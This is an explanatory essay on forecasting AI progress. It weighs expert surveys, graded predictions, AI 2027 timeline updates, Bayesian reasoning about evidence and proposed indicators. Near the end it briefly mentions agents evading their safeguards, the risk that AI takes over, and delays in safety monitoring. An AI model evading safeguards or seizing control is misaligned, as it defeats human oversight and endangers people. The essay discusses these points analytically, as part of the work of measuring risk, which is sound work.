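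By contrast, Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The milestones differ somewhat, but too little to explain a gap of three decades. The panel answered before the autumn's proofs and METR's report on Anthropic, and some members may have changed their minds since.

The panel is also far from unanimous. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Because of that uncertainty, the single date an expert gives is a poor guide even to which outcomes would surprise that expert.

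In June and July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress, but not how likely each was. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that even if AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050. That is more than twice the recent rate, but far short of the transformation that AI companies describe. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a separate survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year under rapid progress.

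Survey results can depend on who counts as an expert. According to a Stanford report, 73% of AI experts think AI will be good for jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* traces the figure to a 2024 Pew survey that counted people as experts if they worked on AI and had written for or spoken at an AI conference. Many of them presumably chose the field because they liked it.

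Much less is known about what staff inside AI companies believe, because their leaders make most of the public statements. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic officially made a similar prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* warns that this doesn't mean most Anthropic employees agree. The article calls the prediction very unlikely to come true, but considers AI that powerful more likely than not within ten years.

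### How the forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, went back over 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters underestimated progress most, along with the public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too fast. Todd includes his own errors, and most of the forecasts below come from his article:

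| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined run rate of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
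| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| AI wins gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad: 2.3% and 8.6% | Superforecasters and experts | It did |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, which makes the underestimate more striking. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's own account of its earlier tournament.

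The LEAP panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That forecast looks better at first, but spreading the 60% evenly over 15 years puts only about 4% on the first year. One such miss would be weak evidence of bad judgement, since events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, but a series of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence.

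However, this evidence is weaker than the length of the list suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that his own forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who wrongly guessed that it wouldn't last would have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming as well as revenue, so the table may count one big mistake several times.

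Experts don't always underestimate AI. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey from six years earlier, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Although AI still couldn't fold laundry, the article judged the predictions "just right" overall.

Sceptics have been wrong about some of AI's capabilities, but caution about its economic effects has been right so far. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". *2025 in AI predictions* records a smaller error by Jessica Taylor, who guessed in 2023 that models would still fail on word puzzles that are easy for people, such as writing 20 words with a set pattern of repetitions. She later marked the prediction as false. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no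 large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared.

Company leaders' predictions look worse when others grade them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and counted only one as correct, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

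Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months. The Ledger would count nearly all of those predictions as misses, so the two assessments are compatible. Many companies had roughly reached the point Amodei described by September 2026, so his forecast was right about the direction but too early. Musk's is harder to defend, since Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, quote him in early 2026 suggesting the same thing for the end of that year. The Ledger also selects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, and five are far too few to establish a success rate.

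### AI 2027, graded by the people who wrote it

The AI Futures Project has compared its AI 2027 scenario with events more carefully than most forecasters do. For each quantity, it estimates how fast events moved relative to the scenario, so a score of 50% means that something took twice as long as predicted. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. It rated most of the qualitative predictions as on schedule, including the prediction that agents for everyday errands would struggle to attract users.

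The scenario forecast that the best model's score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The forecast was 10.5 percentage points too high, and the score had risen by only 2.5 of the expected 13 points, or about a fifth. Comparing scores rather than gains can make a near-term forecast look accurate, because most of the score was already there at the start.

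Other scores depended on which forecast was used for comparison. The 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the group's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on pace. The group preferred the lower figure.

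AI's contribution to research scored worst, at 17%. In a reply to Second Thoughts, a member of the AI Futures Project said this was mainly because the group had changed its mind about the starting point. The project noted elsewhere that METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, had not yet come out when it wrote AI 2027.

The choice of starting point can change the score a lot. Suppose the scenario had AI making research 1.3 times as fast at the start of a year and 1.6 times as fast at the end, and the forecasters later decided that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. The speed-up grew by 0.25 during the year, or 83% of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3, it grew by only 0.05, or 17%. The lower score is strong evidence that the scenario overestimated how useful AI was in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI was becoming more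 useful.

Delays can also sound smaller than they are. In autumn 2025, one reader concluded in *Checking in on AI-2027* that progress was "roughly one month behind" the scenario. The scenario had come out in April, so its predictions for August covered only four months. Taking five months to make four months of predicted progress is 80% of the predicted pace, and at that rate two years of predicted progress would take six months longer.

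By August the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may have come from no longer grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor forecast for SWE-bench. The largest error, at least by the survey the group had chosen, was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The group also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

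In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. A similar measure had been the furthest behind in February. The new estimate is no more reliable than METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

### Why the dates keep moving

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. At the start of 2026, his median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. By spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028. In August he put even odds on a more advanced milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, arriving before 2029, and in November he thought that milestone was likely in 2027.

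A simple version of the group's August model shows why small changes in the evidence have such large effects. It starts with how much AI speeds up coding and subtracts 1, so that a twofold speed-up counts as a gain of 1. It then assumes that the gain doubles at regular intervals until coding is 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. Different starting values give these dates, counting from August 2026:

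| Present speed-up in coding | Time for the gain to double | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | April 2030 |

The first row uses Kokotajlo's median estimates. The second uses the doubling time the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the third uses the 4% speed-up in METR's second trial, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound. People who accept the same model can therefore make forecasts two and a half years apart if they trust different evidence about how useful AI is now.

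Forecasters are right to change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But when a forecaster's predicted date has moved by a year or more twice within a year, both the forecaster and anyone who quotes the date should expect it to move again.

### What people see of AI

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy wrote on X about "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports his complaint that many people base their opinion on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. He also argued that even people who pay $200 a month will see the most dramatic improvement only in technical work such as programming, where computers can check the results and businesses pay well. In his view, AI companies put less effort into everyday questions about writing or advice.

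One product can also contain very different models. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a much older and weaker model, whose knowledge stopped in April 2024. It was among the least advanced models, although people reasonably expect an AI they can speak with to be the most advanced.

People's impressions of AI can also be out of date. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, someone who last tried a leading agent 12 months ago is judging by one with a tenth of the current horizon. Many people have no first-hand impression. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38% of American adults never used AI in everyday life in November 2025, down from 51% in April, while the share using it daily rose from 14% to 21%.

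Two hypothetical users test AI in spring 2025 and again in autumn 2026. One organises conferences and makes 20 everyday requests each time, such as finding a venue or drafting an invitation. She gets 15 good answers in the first test and 18 in the second. The other, a programmer, gives the AI 20 jobs that would each take him a day. It completes 1 in the first test and 14 in the second.

The organiser concludes that AI has improved a little. She still has to check every answer, so it saves her hardly any more time than before. The programmer concludes that AI has transformed his work. Both are right about what they tested. Her requests resemble a saturated benchmark, since only five failures were left to fix, while his tasks are the kind on which AI improves fastest. They would go wrong only by generalising, for instance if she decided that AI had stalled or he told her that her job would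 be gone in a year.

Staff at AI companies use models that outsiders haven't seen, so they may notice a change months earlier. But most of them write code or do AI research, so their experience is no better a guide to AI's progress in conference planning than the programmer's.

Karpathy shows how quickly a well-placed observer can change his mind. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry", and when asked what would take a decade, he answered, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). Axios reported that by the following spring he was spending 16 hours a day instructing groups of agents.

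Parts of this explanation are well supported. Epoch AI and METR have measured faster progress in technical fields, and METR's first trial showed that even skilled programmers can misjudge what AI does for them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the unevenness of language models at length in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. But the claim that people doubt AI *because* they use weak versions of it is still conjecture, since Karpathy was describing the posts he saw on X.

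The polls don't fit the claim very well. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that many more adults use chatbots now than in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily, yet more people expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. Axios also describes "resisters", who understand AI well and want nothing to do with it. Using better AI may convince people that it is powerful without making them like it. A proper test would randomly assign half of a group to receive paid AI agents, then check whether their forecasts changed more than the other half's.

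### Money, reputation and friends

People on every side of the dispute suspect the others' motives, usually with some reason. Company leaders, for example, need investors. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* called these leaders "outrageously motivated" to give the shortest possible timelines, and asked why anyone listens to them when nobody would trust the head of a tobacco company about tobacco.

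Warnings that AI might end the world can also help sell it, because they imply that it is powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. According to Africanews, investors who want faster progress accuse people who warn of catastrophe of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush smaller rivals. Those investors make their own fortunes from AI and spend heavily on politicians who support it. Anthropic is now leading an effort to match that spending.

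Frightening people may attract some investors, but it also attracts regulators and protesters, so it isn't obviously good business. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI companies in September as in "full panic" about the public's dislike of AI and its data centres.

Careers can also depend on warning about AI. Yudkowsky has done so for decades and would presumably find it painful to conclude that he had been wrong. Organisations that study catastrophic risk rely on donors who take it seriously. The AI Futures Project has the year 2027 in the title of its best-known work, and its reputation would have gained from keeping its forecast dates. It nevertheless moved them later during 2025, and in August 2026 it acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views when it chose its estimates.

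Skeptics can also have a professional stake in their views. Marcus and LeCun have been public doubters for years and would have to explain a lot if they changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have an equally visible stake in AI turning out to be a normal technology. We can only guess how much these stakes affect what these people conclude, because nobody can see what they would have thought without them.

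The influence of friendships is easier to trace in the forecasts themselves. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, rather than the 3.5 that the Anthropic surveys suggested, partly out of respect for the judgement of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. This was sensible, and it led him to forecast slower progress. But as with the warnings of November, it makes their agreement weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. The same is true of sceptics who write together and cite each other.

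None of this shows who is right. If a company's chief executive would predict AGI within two years whatever the evidence, the prediction gives listeners no reason to change their beliefs in either direction. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten admits to having often discounted people's claims by guessing at their motives, and found the habit "easy to justify mentally, but also actively misleading". Todd's comparison supports this, at least for the past 18 months. Company leaders had the most money at stake, and their forecasts of AI capability were fairly accurate. Superforecasters had very little at stake, and their forecasts were among the least accurate.

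Motive is more useful for deciding what to check. Who stands to gain matters a great deal when Anthropic's staff say in a poll that AI makes them 12 times as productive, because outsiders can't repeat the measurement. It hardly matters for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since a computer has verified every line.

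## Which measurements would tell fast progress from slow

A measurement can't settle the dispute if both sides expect the same result. In their joint statement in Asterisk, the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams both allowed that AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2028 and the world could still look familiar in early 2029, so that outcome would not favor either side. The teams said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish their predicted futures in advance.

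### How much an observation should change someone's mind

An observation is evidence for fast progress if it is more probable when progress is fast than when it is slow. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and it shows how far to adjust the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone puts the odds of fast progress at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. She thinks an AI agent has a 60% chance of running a small shop at a profit within a year if progress is fast, and a 20% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 3, so success multiplies her odds by 3, making them 3 to 3, or even. To see why, imagine 400 possible worlds, 100 with fast progress and 300 with slow. The agent succeeds in 60 of the fast worlds and 60 of the slow ones, so its success makes fast and slow progress equally likely.

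Failure would also change her odds. Its probability is 40% in the fast worlds and 80% in the slow ones, a ratio of one half, so her odds would fall to 1 to 6, or about 14%. Greenblatt (2025) reasoned similarly in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. There had been fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster.

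If she had instead been waiting for a result with a 90% chance of occurring under fast progress and an 85% chance under slow progress, seeing it would have raised her probability of fast progress only from 25% to 26%. Most new benchmark records are probably similarly weak evidence.

When two indicators share a cause, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second indicator would also have a likelihood ratio of 3 by itself. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9, which would take her from 25% to 75%. But if both indicators rise because companies trained their models on more problems with checkable answers, the second will usually rise when the first does, whether progress is fast or slow. If that happens 95% of the time when progress is fast and 85% of the time when it is slow, the second indicator's ratio is only 1.12, and she should go from 50% to 53%. The measures on which Epoch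 AI found an acceleration in 2024 overlap in this way, since they all depend heavily on programming and mathematics.

A result can also be evidence for a side that didn't expect it. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report had been very unlikely under their own model, but the report still favoured fast progress because sceptics would presumably have given that speed-up an even smaller chance.

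### Newman's list, nearly two years on

In early 2025, the technology writer Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he could argue for, and listed signs the public could use to tell them apart. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

In the slow scenario of Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), models keep improving on well-defined problems with clear answers, but the training methods don't work well on anything else. Tasks that take people more than a few hours are especially hard. AI makes researchers seeking new breakthroughs only about twice as fast, and by 2035 it is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone but hasn't radically changed anything.

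In the fast scenario, machines generate the training data, so more computing power can make up for shortages of both data and talent. AI takes over more and more of the work of improving AI, and agents become widely useful in 2026. Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs. He expected a fast path to show major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The main ones have turned out as follows:

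| Newman's sign of fast progress | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves, including on problems without clear answers | Near-perfect scores on very hard mathematics, but poor papers on open research questions | Half met |
| AI does work that doesn't fit into a chat session | Success on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | Largely met |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | On real tasks at two AI companies, 80% success only on tasks of minutes | Not met for reliability |
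| People use agents widely for tasks lasting hours | Common in programming and AI research | Met in technical work |
| Use spreads well beyond early adopters | About a quarter of US workplaces use AI at all | Not met |
| A larger model brings broad gains, preferably in 2025 | OpenAI's pretraining began improving much faster in early 2026 | Partly met, late |
| A fundamental breakthrough each year, ideally in continuous learning | Models still struggle to learn reliably from experience | Not met in public |

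The evidence for the last row comes from Naam's *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, published in October. A company might have made such a breakthrough and kept it secret.

Newman's fast scenario is behind schedule, because several of the signs he expected by the end of 2026 are missing. His slow scenario was wrong on one important point. Agents now succeed about half the time on some tasks that take people 27 hours, so problems longer than a few hours were not the obstacle he described. But those tasks have checkable answers, and the slow scenario's other prediction, that AI would improve much less on everything else, has held up fairly well.

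Two of the most impressive results of 2026, high scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and faster research at AI companies, are weaker evidence for either scenario than they seem. Both scenarios include high FrontierMath scores. Both also include faster research, since even in the slow scenario AI doubles the speed of some researchers. METR's estimate for Anthropic favours the fast scenario only because it concerns progress itself and not just researchers' output.

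The lack of adoption is weak evidence against fast progress. Newman warned that regulation and entrenched interests could hold adoption back even while AI improved quickly. He thought inertia would be less of an obstacle if AI could adapt to a workplace as easily as a new employee, because people would have fewer reasons to put off using it.

### Indicators for the next few years

Newman set dates but few numbers, so people can disagree about whether a sign has appeared. The table below gives both. Where an entry cites a source, the threshold comes from that source or follows from its forecast. The other thresholds are new proposals, mostly based on whether recent growth continues or returns to an older, slower rate.

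| Indicator and latest reading | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on checkable tasks (up to 27 hours, November 2026) | 300 hours or more by the end of 2027 | 100 hours or less | Very few tasks are long enough to measure it |
| OpenAI agents' success on real research tasks of 4–8 hours (35%, October 2026) | 80% or more by October 2027 | 60% or less | Researchers change which tasks they delegate |
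| Agents' papers on open research questions that the original researchers would accept (none of two, 2026) | At least half of 20 or more papers by the end of 2027 | One in ten or fewer | Graders know that an AI wrote the paper |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index, compared with its growth before October 2025 (1.9 times) | 4 times or more by the end of 2027 | 2 times or less | Anthropic controls the data, and AI may not be the cause |
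| Share of their team that OpenAI researchers would give up to keep their agents (40%, autumn 2026) | Nearly all by the end of 2027 (from the forecast by Lifland and colleagues) | 60% or less | Nobody has to act on the answer |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic ($105 billion, August 2026) | $450 billion or more by the end of 2027 | $180 billion or less | Prices and accounting methods change |
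| Shortfall of young workers in exposed US occupations (19%, June 2026) | 35% or more by June 2028 | 25% or less | Other causes affect the same occupations |
| US white-collar unemployment (4.0% for all workers, November 2026) | 17.9% in 2030 (Anthropic Institute) | 2.9–4.5% in 2030 (Anthropic Institute) | A recession could also raise it |

The time horizon would reach about 350 hours by the end of 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, and about 100 hours at the older seven-month rate. The revenue thresholds assume that sales either triple or grow by 50% each year. The calculation for OpenAI's tasks uses the odds of success, which rose 3.6-fold between March and October. If the odds kept growing at that rate for another year, the success rate would reach 83%. At half that rate, it would reach 62%.

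A reading between the two thresholds, such as a time horizon of 180 hours, would not strongly favour either view. The eight rows are also not all independent evidence. Better training on checkable tasks would raise the first two measurements together, and a recession worsens both unemployment and young workers' prospects.

A deeper problem with the proposed threshold for Anthropic's index is that one more point might represent a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data can show which of two models is better but not how much better. If so, "four times the growth" in the index doesn't necessarily mean four times the growth in the models' capability, and the figure means little unless results on real work change as well.

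Answers to the question about giving up colleagues are still far from their limit, so it can register more change than most survey questions. Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model combined with a mid-career engineer's help. However much AI improves, only one more person can change sides in that poll. OpenAI put the question about colleagues to 101 research staff, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. It also asked how much computing power they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%.

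### Which indicators come first, and which can be gamed

Pretraining loss can change months before anyone has a product to test. Benchmark scores change next, then success on real work, revenue, hiring and finally unemployment. *Work from AI Watersheds Phase 2*, notes from a 2025 project in which Newman and other researchers looked for useful measurements, also treats applications as lagging behind models. It suggests that a slowdown would appear first in the time horizon.

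Employment could take a long time to respond to advances in AI capability. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI becoming able to do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than three years and 50% on less than ten. By those estimates, if AI reached that level at the end of 2027, there would still be an even chance that people held most of those jobs at the end of 2037. Normal unemployment in 2030 would therefore be poor evidence against fast progress in capability.

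An early indicator also needs a known threshold that marks the outcome it is meant to predict. The AI Futures Project used to forecast the automation of coding from time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and it also uses revenue. Both are more clearly connected to useful work, but the speedup measure relies on people's estimates of their own speed.

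Some indicators become unreliable once companies try to improve them. A company can train a model for a particular benchmark, and a manager can raise the number of agent hours or lines of code by asking staff for more. OpenAI says that such activity counts are easy to gather but hard to interpret. In its September report, the company also says that fewer researchers were attending the sessions where colleagues help them fix failed experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Nobody had a reason to manipulate attendance, so the decline is a fairly trustworthy sign that agents had taken over some of this work, although it doesn't measure how much faster research became.

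The unemployment rate is the hardest of these numbers for an AI company to manipulate, but it is also the last to change. Anyone who wants an early answer has to use measures that are easier to distort, and check them against each other.

### Why catastrophe needs its own evidence

No indicator in the table is enough to answer all three questions. A time horizon of 300 hours would be strong evidence about the pace of progress on checkable tasks. It would be much weaker evidence about jobs, because employers might still not trust agents with messier work, and it would show nothing about the agents' goals. If researchers could rule out a recession, high unemployment would show that AI was disrupting work, but not whether people were losing control of AI.

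Evidence about the risk of catastrophe has to come mostly from tests of dangerous abilities and from records of how often agents evade their safeguards. Such tests were among the best questions that the 2023 adversarial collaboration found. Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the risk over the next three years is 2% or 20%. The probability of three safe years is 98% in the first case and 80% in the second, so after three safe years, the probability she gives to the 20% figure should fall only from 50% to 45%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it might come too late to be useful.

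Warning signs can also arrive late, even when a company has defined them in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, almost four months later. If a takeover could come within six to 12 months, as Christiano warned, a four-month delay would use up at least a third of the time to respond.

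### What would make the evidence better

Forecasters can start by defining their thresholds more precisely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions its author made in January about AI that year. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. That prediction seemed to have failed after AI proved dozens of theorems that summer, but a closer look made the result less clear. A better prediction would specify how much help people may give, which journals count, and who decides whether it came true.

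Companies' own goals need the same precision. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both can be true, because the goal as described didn't include a success rate. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching it would be much better evidence if OpenAI said now what the system must do, how often it must succeed, and which outsiders will judge.

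Two people who bet have to agree on such details, and each has a reason not to exaggerate. They also have to choose something on which their predictions differ. But bets can take a long time to settle. Lee made one about self-driving vehicles with a friend in 2010 and won it only in March 2026. For AI, a series of one-year bets on the indicators above would be more useful than one large bet on superintelligence. Betting odds are a poor guide to the risk that AI will kill everyone, because nobody could collect on that bet.

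AI companies hold much of the most useful evidence. In March 2025, METR's *AI Action Plan comment* urged the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. OpenAI now says the law should require it and its rivals to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Sceptics such as Naam want the same information. He notes that Google has followed OpenAI in publishing how often its agents succeed on real tasks of different lengths. Agreement on the need for this data is unusually wide, presumably because each side expects the data to support its view.

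The rules would have to make companies measure the same things in the same way. For instance, every company could regularly test new models on one fixed sample of its researchers' past tasks, so that changes in what people delegate would not affect the trend. Another good measure, suggested in the Watersheds notes, is how much computing power a company now needs to train a model as capable as GPT-4. A faster fall in that amount would be fairly direct evidence that algorithms were improving faster. The reports should also include unreleased models, since those are the ones companies use in their own research. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that companies should disclose such models' dangerous capabilities and give whistleblowers much stronger protection, but need not disclose everything about the models.

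Outside access makes a company's claims more credible, especially if the outsiders can publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Missing evidence limits how much a report should change a reader's mind. In another invented example, a reader thinks METR would report a doubling of speed 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the report would raise the reader's probability of a doubling from 25% to 57%. If the published data let other researchers rule out most possible errors, so that the chance of a false report fell to 5%, the ratio would be 16 and the probability would rise to 84%.

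A second team of evaluators with the same access could provide some of that assurance without revealing the company's methods. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. They could report changes as they happen, whereas METR's study took 11 weeks.

New tests of messy work are probably needed most, because the two sides' predictions differ most there. Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between tidy and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. But long tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks. AI may also soon saturate them.

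Researchers can save some of that cost by using existing work. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers, a method that AI as Normal Technology calls "shadow evaluation." The answers aren't online, and experts have already spent months on the questions. Twenty such studies, with graders who don't know which papers an AI wrote, would be far more informative than two. Employers could also lend evaluators the tests they give job applicants, on condition that the tests stay secret.

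Another approach is to compare costs. METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the cheaper choice only below that budget. METR tried this on the public contest to train nanoGPT quickly, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for every 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. The measure has no maximum score, and it would show whether AI could keep finding improvements after the cheap ones had been made. However, METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the contest is not a very messy task because it has an exact score.

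The most realistic tests give AI a job and track the results over time. Wiblin describes a real café and shop in which AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. One café can't establish a trend, but a large company could introduce agents in randomly chosen branches first and compare their profits with those of the other branches. The Watersheds notes also propose trials with three groups: people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone began to match people working with AI, on messy work as well as scored tasks, that would be very hard to reconcile with slow progress. Forecasts of full automation in 2027 would be equally hard to defend if people working with AI stayed well ahead of AI alone for several years.
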